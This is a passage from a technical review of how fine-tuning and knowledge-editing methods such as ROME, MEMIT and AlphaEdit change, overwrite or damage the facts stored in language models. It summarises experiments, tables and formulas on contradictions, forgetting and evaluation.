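The researchers then tried to limit the damage by updating only 8,000 neurons at a time. They chose these neurons in several ways, such as by how much earlier training had changed them. Updating only the least-used neurons kept recall of old facts above 98% when the model learned new facts, but no choice of neurons worked for contradictions. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of old facts that GPT-2 small still recalled, followed by the percentage of contradictions it learned.

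| Neurons updated | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| Least used in earlier training | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| Most used in earlier training | 62.2 / 97.2 | 53.0 / 93.6 | 20.0 / 99.5 |
| Largest gradient on the contradictions | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| Largest gradient, excluding the most used | 63.8 / 96.4 | 53.1 / 76.0 | 24.0 / 99.3 |
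| Random | 82.7 / 38.0 | 50.8 / 19.3 | 19.4 / 66.3 |

When training updated the least-used neurons, the model kept its old facts after ten contradictions, but only because it learned almost none of the contradictions. With 1,000 contradictions, the same method lost most of the old facts, and the model learned only slightly more than a quarter of the new answers. GPT-2 XL also lost much of its old knowledge in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions, and GPT-J-6B showed the same trend.

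Contradictions were also slower to learn. When Clemente and colleagues trained all the weights until the model had learned its examples, contradictions took twice as many epochs as new facts. This is close to what we would expect from the worked example, but it may be a coincidence, since real training does not adjust logits directly.

They conclude that overwriting stored facts is the wrong way to update a model. They think it would be better for the model to keep both the old and new versions of a fact, along with their context, as people do with Pluto's classifications.

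### Does the contradiction itself do the damage?

Longer training may explain part of the greater loss, but it can't explain all of it. Clemente and colleagues also trained the models with LoRA, using the same settings for new facts and contradictions. The models learned fewer of the contradictions and still lost their old knowledge.

Other differences between the two conditions are harder to rule out. The contradicted facts came from the previous stage of fine-tuning, so the experiment tested conflict with recently memorized sentences rather than with pretrained knowledge. The researchers taught the facts first because they could find only 600 suitable facts that GPT-2 small already knew. But a model may store a fact it has just memorized differently from one that appeared in thousands of pretraining documents.

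The models trained on contradictions also went through an extra stage of fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of contradiction, the researchers would have needed a control with a third stage of another 1,000 new facts, and they report none. They ran the smaller tests, with 10 and 100 examples, only for contradictions, so we don't know how many old facts GPT-2 small would have lost after training to convergence on ten new ones.

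When all the weights were free to change, ten contradictions did at least as much damage as 1,000. If the contradictions themselves were the main cause, a hundred times as many should have done more harm. Training repeatedly on a tiny dataset may be part of the problem. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed a model's weights more than 24 steps spread over varied examples. It also cites earlier evidence that forgetting increases with the distance the weights move. A fair test would therefore need to match both conditions on how far the weights moved, as well as on the number of steps.

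The choice of new facts may also have made them look safer than they are. Clemente and colleagues describe CounterFact as a source of potentially known information, because pretraining had probably exposed the models to some of its facts. They do not say whether the 1,000 new facts came from CounterFact or from the facts they invented about imaginary people. Partly known facts would be easier to add, and unusual names might help keep the invented facts separate from the network's old knowledge.

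New facts have done more damage in other studies. The PaLM 2 model that Gekhman and colleagues trained only on Unknown facts lost about 40 points of accuracy on its best-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on a mix of known and new facts. Its accuracy on held-out facts first rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had finished learning them. Accuracy stayed stable when they repeated the training without the new facts.

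The damage from adding new facts also depends on the learning rate. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it with multiple-choice questions. At a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, the model answered 94% of the questions about the new facts correctly, but its accuracy on existing facts fell from 58% to 41% for related kinds of fact and from 71% to 56% for unrelated kinds. At a fifth of that learning rate, it lost only three points on each, but it answered just 23% of the new questions correctly. But when the model had to write its own answers, its accuracy on the unrelated facts rose slightly at the higher learning rate, from 17% to 22%.

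Tests can miss damage from new facts, depending on when they are run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model pretrained on synthetic biographies and then fine-tuned only on new facts stopped recalling the old ones. Its recall returned as training on the same new facts continued, and later declined more slowly. Changing only where the new answers lay made the model forget steadily instead. Clemente's team tested its models only after they had learned the new facts, so it could have missed a similar collapse and recovery during training.

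Fine-tuning can therefore cause severe damage without contradicting anything the model knows. Contradictions may still make the damage worse, and the LoRA result is some evidence that they do. But the 93% and 18% from GPT-2 small are a poor guide to how much worse contradictions are in general, because nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a current model with facts from pretraining, equally improbable answers and equal changes to the weights.

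### Recognizing a contradiction before training on it

If contradictions do need special treatment, developers must be able to find them in a dataset. Clemente and colleagues trained classifiers to tell familiar, novel and contradicting facts apart, and these could serve as a detector. They ran each statement through GPT-2 small and computed the gradients that training on it would produce, without updating the weights. For each layer, they summarized the neurons' activity and gradients with statistics such as the mean, minimum and maximum, and gave these to the classifiers.

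The highest accuracy in the main results was 94.7%, on the pretrained model. Accuracy reached 99.5% on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the familiar facts, probably because facts a model has just memorized produce almost no gradient.

The detector also works without access to the network's internals. A classifier that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98.3% on the pretrained model, and 85.2% when given only four probabilities for the words of the statement. This fits the arithmetic above, because a contradiction leaves a clear pattern in the output, where one answer is very likely and the taught one is very unlikely.

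These accuracies may not carry over to real updates. The novel statements contained names such as Zara Zorin and the Floating Academia of Zephyria, so a classifier could recognize many of them by their strange vocabulary instead of by the model's lack of knowledge. In practice, a detector would have to distinguish a new detail about a well-known politician from a correction to an old one, and the experiment included few such cases.

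The contradicting class also has a problem. The researchers planned to use 1,000 statements of each kind but found only 600 facts that were familiar to the pretrained model, GPT-2 small. If they kept all 1,000 contradictions, some must have conflicted with facts outside that set. By the definitions used here, those contradictions would be new facts that happened to be false.

### Surprising words leak into other contexts

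Training a model on an unlikely statement can also make it use words from that statement where they don't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this effect *priming*. One of their training texts described hurricanes as popular gathering places and ended by associating joy with the color vermilion. After training on this text, the model also gave vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

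The researchers measured the effect with the Outlandish dataset, which contains 1,320 short texts written mostly by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text uses one of 12 keywords, three each for colors, places, jobs and foods. Each keyword has 110 texts in 11 categories, which range from true statements through invented stories and deliberate falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. The researchers could therefore vary how surprising a keyword was by changing its context.

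The model learned one text at a time. During ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, the researchers replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the chosen text, for 20 batches in a row. They also ran versions with continued pretraining on Wikipedia. Then they gave the model prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

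$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_T)}\right]$$

The average is over the test prompts (X<sub>T</sub>). A score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as probable on average in contexts unrelated to the training text.

Sun and colleagues tested eight measurements that might predict this score before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in the training text. The keyword usually leaked into other contexts when this probability was below about 0.001, and leaked very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and it appeared after only three exposures to a text, with 20 batches between exposures.

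The pattern holds within individual keywords. All 110 texts with the same keyword share the same test prompts, so the probability in the ratio's denominator is the same for each, and the pattern among them can't be explained by rare words having more room to grow. Rewriting a text to make its keyword less surprising also reduced the leakage, which is good evidence that the surprise helps to cause it.

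In the worked example, the false capital started at 0.0001, below this threshold, and the correct county started at 0.02, above it, so we might expect only the false capital to leak. But a new fact can also start below the threshold. If the model has never heard of someone, their unusual surname may start at far less than 0.001, even though the model has no stored answer that the surname contradicts.

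Outlandish includes both texts that contradict known facts and texts that add new claims. In one, archaeologists find an ancient compass that once pointed the way to a nearby source of haggis, which is odd but contradicts no particular fact. Another falsely describes a compass as a device for measuring the temperature of a geyser. Both texts end with "haggis", which is surprising in each context. Sun and colleagues did not compare contradictions with equally improbable new statements, so we can't tell from their experiment whether contradiction adds anything to the effect of surprise. They did find that surprise predicts leakage across a wide range of texts, most of which were not simple corrections of a known fact.

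Keywords leaked much less into prompts on a different theme, so a text about vermilion had little effect on questions about jobs. When a model learned two texts on different themes at once, each leaked about as much as it did alone. The link between surprise and leakage was much weaker when a text was only put in the prompt than when the model was trained on it. Training on 100 statements from CounterFact, the dataset used in the GPT-2 experiments, produced a narrower range of leakage than training on Outlandish.

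Leakage also differs from the loss of held-out facts, because a word can become a hundred times more likely and still be too unlikely to change the model's answer. In some cases, though, the taught word did replace an answer the model had given with high confidence, such as gray for the color of sand.

The size of the change that training has to make may help to explain why contradictions take longer to learn, but it doesn't explain in general why surprising words spread. Raising a word's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 takes a larger change than raising it from 0.1, and a larger change might have more side effects. If so, the keyword should leak more as the model learns the text better. Sun and colleagues tested this by following each model through its first five training steps, and found the pattern in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The pattern was also weaker in a version of PaLM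 2 that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the difference doesn't come from the network's architecture alone. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

### When the old answer survives

A model can learn a contradiction and still keep the original fact. Wu and colleagues took 2,000 true facts about capitals, mothers, authors, universities and the categories things belong to, and replaced each answer with a false one, such as Paris for the capital of Germany. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in two stages. In the first, the model memorized each subject and false answer with a meaningless token between them. In the second, it learned from ordinary questions what that token stood for.

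Before this training, the model answered 30% of the original questions correctly. The table compares the results for those known facts with the results for the rest. Here an answer counts as given if it appears anywhere in the model's output.

| Answers after training | Facts known before | Facts not known before |
|---|---|---|
| False answer only | 29.1% | 55.6% |
| Both true and false answers | 37.2% | Not reported separately |
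| True answer only | 12.2% | 7.1% gave the true answer |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

The model gave the false answer for about two thirds of the facts it had known, at least as often as for the facts it had not known, so prior knowledge evidently did not prevent it from learning false answers. This is possibly because models tend to know more about familiar subjects, and may also learn any answer about a familiar subject more easily, even a wrong one. The comparison is rough, since the known and unknown facts may also have differed in other ways, such as the share that concerned capitals.

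Prior knowledge did affect how completely the false answer took over. The true answer still appeared for almost half of the known facts, usually alongside the false one. A test that checked for only one answer would have counted many of these facts as successfully replaced or as unharmed, depending on whether it checked for the false answer or the true one.

The model also gave the true answer to 7.1% of the questions it had previously got wrong, although it had been trained on a false answer to each. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, and others may be stored facts that became easier to retrieve with practice on the question format.

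### Reasoning from a premise that contradicts the model

Fine-tuning can also teach a model what to do when a prompt contradicts its knowledge. The model only has to ignore the stored fact for one question and use the rest of its knowledge, because the developer isn't trying to replace the fact.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this with questions about cause and effect. Some prompts added a premise the model could not have known, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and then asked whether heavy rain improves his health. Others contradicted what the model knew, for example by saying that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and then asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. In both cases the model had to combine the premise with a fact it already knew. Every question had a yes-or-no answer,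 so random guessing would score 50%.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o and GPT-5 correctly answered 60–75% of the questions with added premises and close to 50% of those with contradicting premises. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with worked explanations raised its accuracy on added premises to about 90%, but improved its accuracy on contradicting premises only slightly.

The models failed only when the premise conflicted with what they knew, and scored at least 90% when it agreed. Yamin and colleagues suggest that an added premise is a milder form of contradiction. A model has no stored fact about Timmy, but it likely assigns a low probability to rain making children eat vegetables. This fits the results for Outlandish, where the probability of a word mattered across many kinds of statement. It also fits the uneven predictions that Zucchet and colleagues' small models made about unfamiliar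 people.

Commercial models are given extra training to answer factually, which may make them less likely to accept a false premise. To remove this influence, Yamin and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned it on questions with premises that replaced one of these facts. This model failed in the opposite way from GPT-4o. It quickly learned to repeat the name given in the premise, and it kept doing so when the premise was irrelevant to the question, even though a third of its training examples had irrelevant premises.

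The small model did well when fine-tuning did not contradict its stored facts. When the researchers fine-tuned it to write out its intermediate steps using those facts, it reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning itself had not destroyed its ability to use them. The small model also learned when to override a stored fact, but only when the researchers mixed the contradicting premises into pretraining, alongside the facts themselves. Its accuracy then approached 100% on every type of question.

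## What have experiments on editing single facts shown?

*Knowledge editing* means altering a model's weights to change its answers about one or more chosen facts, ideally without changing anything else. Developers want it because pretraining a model again each time a fact changes is too expensive. Editing experiments are useful for studying contradictions with pretrained knowledge because most edits try to replace an existing answer, and researchers usually check how the edit affects answers about other facts.

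In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately teach the model something false. If they taught it a footballer's new club and it then named that club, it might have learned about the transfer in pretraining. Almost no pretraining text places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so a model that does so after an edit must have learned it from the edit. False answers also make the test harder, because the model usually gives them a low probability before the edit. However, developers mostly want to make true updates, and results for falsehoods may not carry over to them.

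### Limiting how far the weights can move

An early experiment showed that a few edits can do a lot of damage. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) used BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. They first fine-tuned it on T-REx, a dataset of 34,039 facts, after which it answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly. They then picked 32 facts and replaced each answer with another of the same type. In an example from a second dataset, they changed the location of the Della Pia Glacier from Antarctica to Asia.

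When they trained the last of the model's 12 blocks on these 32 changed facts alone, the model learned most of them and forgot nearly everything else. The researchers then repeated the training with a limit on how far any single weight could move from its starting value:

$$\max_i |\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}| \le \delta$$

Here θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the weights before the edit and θ for the weights after it. Whenever a training step pushed a weight past the limit δ, the program moved it back.

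| Training on 32 changed facts | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on all other facts (50.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the weights | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| With the best limit | 77.8% | 43.4% |

With the limit, the model kept most of its other knowledge and lost only about five points of accuracy on the changed facts. The limit worked less well with more edits. With 512 changed facts, the best single block gave 73% accuracy on the changed facts and only 21% on the others. Adding unchanged facts to every training batch made little difference and sometimes worsened the results with 512 edits.

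Zhu and colleagues also tested a model called FaE, which keeps a separate table of facts alongside its weights. Changing only the table produced the new answer for just 47% of the edited facts, apparently because the weights still favored the old answers. When they also trained the weights that connect the table to the output, the figure rose to 75%, but accuracy on other facts fell by three points.

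BERT-Base had learned only about half of the facts in the dataset, so some of the 32 changes may not have contradicted anything it had learned. The damage therefore can't be attributed to contradiction alone.

### How CounterFact scores an edit

Later researchers mostly used CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for testing edits in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They had found true facts unsatisfactory because a model may already know them. GPT-2 XL scored 22% on zsRE, a set of questions with true answers, before any editing. zsRE also tested for damage to other facts by checking a randomly chosen unrelated fact, and the score on this test barely changed whichever editing method they tried. Damage is most likely among similar subjects, which a random choice will usually miss.

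CounterFact has 21,919 records, somewhat more than the version that Clemente and colleagues describe. One of them moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. After the edit, the researchers compare the probabilities of the two cities in three kinds of prompt:

| Measure | Example prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (the edit itself) | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
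| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| Neighborhood | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara is more probable than Glasgow |

Each record has two paraphrases and ten neighborhood prompts. The neighborhood prompts are about other subjects with the same original answer, which in this record are other organizations based in Ankara. If the edit has merely taught the model to output "Glasgow" after any mention of a headquarters, it will pass on the edited prompt and its paraphrases but fail on the neighborhood prompts.

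The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three measures, which is low if any one of them is low. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100% on efficacy, 96.6% on paraphrases and 10.3% on neighbors. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 69%, but the harmonic mean is 25.5%.

These measures compare only two answers, so an edit passes the efficacy test if the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even if its most probable answer is Istanbul. Some records also may not contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of the records, and GPT-J did so in 16%.

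### ROME: inserting one fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues created CounterFact to test their own editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To decide which weights to edit, they looked for the part of the network that retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the activity at every layer. They ran each prompt again after adding random noise to the subject, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the original activity at one layer and one token.

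Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at a single middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, so the researchers chose one of them to edit.

They treat this layer as a store of *keys* and *values*. The first half of the layer turns its input into a key, a vector that represents the subject. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix, *W*, to produce a value, a vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject. To move Gazi University to Glasgow, ROME takes three steps:

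1. **Find the key.** The program runs the model on several short random texts that end in "Gazi University" and averages the keys that the layer produces at the last token of the name.
2. **Find a value that gives the new answer.** With the weights fixed, it searches for an output vector that makes the model complete the headquarters prompt with "Glasgow". It also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Gazi University is a", so that the university remains a university.
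3. **Store the pair.** It changes *W* so that the key now produces the new value.

The third step uses this formula, in which *k*<sub>∗</sub> is the key and *v*<sub>∗</sub> is the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*<sub>∗</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>∗</sub>. The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. The matrix *C* records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 keys taken from Wikipedia.

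An invented example shows what *C* does. Suppose each key has only two numbers. The key for Gazi University is (0.6, 0.8), the key for another subject is (0, 1), and *d* is the change that the edit makes to Gazi University's value. If ordinary text uses both directions equally, the edit also changes the other subject's value by 0.8*d*. If text uses the second direction nine times as heavily as the first, *C*<sup>−1</sup> shrinks the update in that direction, and the other subject's value changes by only 0.21*d*. ROME therefore reduces each edit in the directions that text uses most, but some of the change still reaches other facts.

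The table gives the results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the weights | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning with no limit on how much the weights could change spread the new answer to neighboring subjects. A limit similar to the one in the BERT experiment prevented this, but the model then often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well both at leaving neighboring subjects unchanged and at giving the new answer to reworded prompts. After one ROME edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model wrote that the tower stood across from St. Peter's Basilica, a detail that the edit had not supplied.

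Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as the more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. For each layer, MEMIT looks for the matrix that gives the smallest total squared error over the old facts and all the new ones together. The solution is an update to *W*:

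$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

*K*<sub>1</sub> contains the keys of the new facts, and *R* contains the difference between each new value and the layer's current output. *C*<sub>0</sub> represents the old facts, whose exact keys are unknown. It is a scaled version of ROME's *C*, and a larger scale preserves the old facts better but makes the new ones fit less closely. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error on each fact.

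MEMIT also spreads its edits across several layers, because smaller changes to any one layer tend to do less harm. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It first calculates the total change needed in layer 8's output for each fact. It then edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of that change, measures what remains, edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of the remainder, and continues in the same way until the edit to layer 8 produces whatever is left.

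"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" reports using MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J in one batch. The edited model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one on 98.9% of the edited prompts (efficacy) and 88.6% of paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it favored the true answer 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before editing (neighborhood score). ROME, which had to make the same edits one after another, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy, but its neighborhood score was 46.9% and the model's text became extremely repetitive.

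### What happens after many edits in a row

Facts change at different times, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested repeated editing by making CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time, each about a different subject.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the neighborhood score fell steadily and the model began to forget earlier edits. It also got worse at ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, the model abruptly lost almost all the earlier edits and failed the language tasks, and new edits stopped working. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many edits as with ROME, and GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits before a similar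 breakdown.

Gupta and colleagues traced each ROME breakdown to a single edit, which also ruined the model when they made it first. Such "disabling edits" moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. MEMIT had no such edits, since the one that finally broke the model did no comparable harm when made first.

The sudden failure was largely due to a bug in ROME's code. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that most of the edits that could break a model on their own had a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the problem to the original implementation. With a corrected version, GPT-J went through 5,000 edits in a row without collapsing.

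*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also prevents the collapse, by always computing the keys for each edit with random text in front of the subject. In the problem cases, these keys differ greatly from those the model produces when the subject comes first, so the new answer appeared reliably only if the researchers also put random text in front of the test prompt.

The gradual decline is harder to explain as a software fault. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested edited versions of GPT-2 XL and two Llama models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. Scores tended to fall as the number of edits grew, and as MEMIT edited more facts at once. Llama 1 scored close to zero on every task after a single edit with an older method, which changes a few neurons that seem to express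 a fact.

The researchers attribute the decline to accumulated weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size, and after 15 edits, 73% had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the 40% of each update that changes the weights most in relative terms and sets the rest of the update to zero. This preserved over 94% of the editing performance and reduced the damage on most tasks. The researchers did not establish whether it would work for larger numbers of edits.

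### AlphaEdit: keeping edits away from stored facts

MEMIT's formula balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is instead designed to prevent damage to old facts, by restricting each update to directions that those facts' keys hardly use.

The method begins with *K*<sub>0</sub>, a matrix of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts that represents the model's existing knowledge. From these keys, the program works out which directions the old facts use, and builds a projection matrix, *P*, that removes them from any update. If Δ is the update, the model adds Δ*P* to its weights, and the old facts' values stay the same:

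$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the invented example with two-number keys, the old fact's key was (0, 1), so the projection removes the part of the update in the second direction and leaves only the first direction for the edit. Gazi University's key, (0.6, 0.8), has a component of 0.6 in the first direction, so the update must be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as strong in that direction to produce the full change *d*. The old fact's value then doesn't change. However, the method requires a larger update, and it would fail if the new key had no component outside the protected directions.

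For a series of edits, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimize three terms:

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The first term makes the new keys, *K*<sub>1</sub>, produce the new values, *V*<sub>1</sub>. The second keeps the update small, and the third preserves the facts that earlier edits stored, whose keys are in *K*<sub>p</sub>.

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. Their fluency measure falls when a model's text becomes repetitive.

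| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 635 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% | 234 |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 437 |
| RECT | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% | 527 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 622 |

AlphaEdit did best on every measure, but its neighborhood score still fell by more than 21 points. The equation guarantees protection only for the sampled keys. Even that protection is approximate, because no direction is completely unused in practice, so the program treats a direction as free if the old keys use it very little. The neighbors of an edited subject may also have keys that the sample of Wikipedia facts doesn't represent well.

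AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT also varies by model. MEMIT failed badly on Llama 3, but on GPT-J it reached 98.6% efficacy and a neighborhood score of 63.6%. AlphaEdit has done poorly in tests of whether a model believes an edited fact rather than just repeating it.

### Facts that should change along with the edit

Besides changing facts it should leave alone, an edit can fail to change facts that depend on the edited one. If an edit moves a footballer to a club in another country, the model should also change its answers about which league he plays in and where he lives. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these consequences *ripple effects* and built a dataset, RippleEdits, to test them.

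One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The tests then cover six things:

- **Logical consequences:** Prince should now be Carminowe's brother as well.
- **Facts about the new answer:** questions about the professions of Prince's siblings should now take Carminowe into account.
- **Facts that lead to the subject:** Carminowe should count as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
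- **Other names:** the edit should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson".
- **Other correct answers:** Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- **Unrelated facts about the subject:** Prince's mother should stay the same.

The researchers tested only successful edits, and used only questions whose underlying facts the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and an older editor called MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the six tests. The edited models nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but they often failed on logical consequences of the edit, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more connected facts, so editing a fact about one leaves more to update.

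When a ROME edit failed, the model usually didn't give its original answer either. Among 200 failures on Llama, the model gave the original answer in 20.5% of cases, replied with something like "unknown" in 45%, and produced a wrong answer or irrelevant text in the rest. The failed edits had disrupted related knowledge without updating it correctly.

The best results came from a method that doesn't change the weights. The researchers put the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that", and then asked the question. On average this beat ROME by 29 points on Llama and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Both models evidently still contained much of the knowledge needed to work out the consequences, and used it better when the new fact was in the prompt than when ROME had written it into a layer. More recently, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through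 Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treated an edit and its neighboring facts as a single optimization problem.

### Stricter tests and better fine-tuning

Newer studies suggest that the standard scores overstated how well the editing methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual evaluation with one closer to real use, on the same edits to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits can't explain the lower scores under the realistic evaluation. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded under the usual evaluation, then under the realistic one.

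| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 → 56.2 | 100 → 86.7 | 100 → 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 99.7 → 47.8 | 94.2 → 33.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 → 74.1 | 99.6 → 83.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 99.7 → 79.7 | 92.9 → 55.2 |

Every method did worse on every dataset, which suggests that the evaluation was a major cause. Under the realistic evaluation, ROME did best on zsRE, but fine-tuning did slightly better on the other two datasets.

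Fine-tuning had done badly in many earlier comparisons, partly because of how researchers applied it. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) points out that editing studies typically trained a model on one fact until the model had fully learned it, then moved on to the next without returning. Later facts could then overwrite earlier ones, and training on single examples gave unstable gradients that could harm the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches of different facts and goes through the whole set several times. When real updates arrive together, as they often do, developers can train on them this way.

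Older results fit this explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-J on one fact after another made it forget all but a few of its earlier edits. But when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 true facts together, it learned 70% of them, compared with 21% when they used ROME. They suggested that fine-tuning did better because it trained on the whole set in a single run.

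Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, computed the loss only on the answer, not the prompt, and trained on paraphrases so that the model would learn more than one wording. To protect other knowledge, they also trained on facts that the edit should not change, either chosen at random or similar to the edited fact. With these changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialized editing methods on zsRE and CounterFact.

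This is a better result than Zhu and colleagues got when they mixed unchanged facts into their training batches, though the models and tests differed. Adding similar facts is also close to training for CounterFact's neighborhood test, so the scores may overstate how well the method protects other kinds of knowledge. Still, the weak fine-tuning results in older editing studies are poor evidence that fine-tuning itself can't change facts cleanly.

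### Do true updates cost less than false ones?

If false facts do more damage than true ones, the results from CounterFact exaggerate the damage from real updates. Larger sets of true updates now exist. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit from real changes to Wikidata. It has more than 500,000 question-answer pairs and is designed to grow as Wikidata changes. They use it to compare editing methods with continued fine-tuning and with *retrieval*, in which the model looks up facts in an outside source. But a fair comparison of true and false updates also needs false updates of the same number and kind.

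The MEMIT study came close to comparing true and false edits. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into one copy of GPT-J and 10,000 false ones from CounterFact into another. After the true edits, accuracy on random unrelated facts barely changed, going from 27.0% to 26.6%. After the false edits, the neighborhood score, which tests facts about similar subjects, fell by almost ten points. These drops can't be compared directly, because the test on random facts had proved insensitive to damage, while similar subjects are where damage is most likely.

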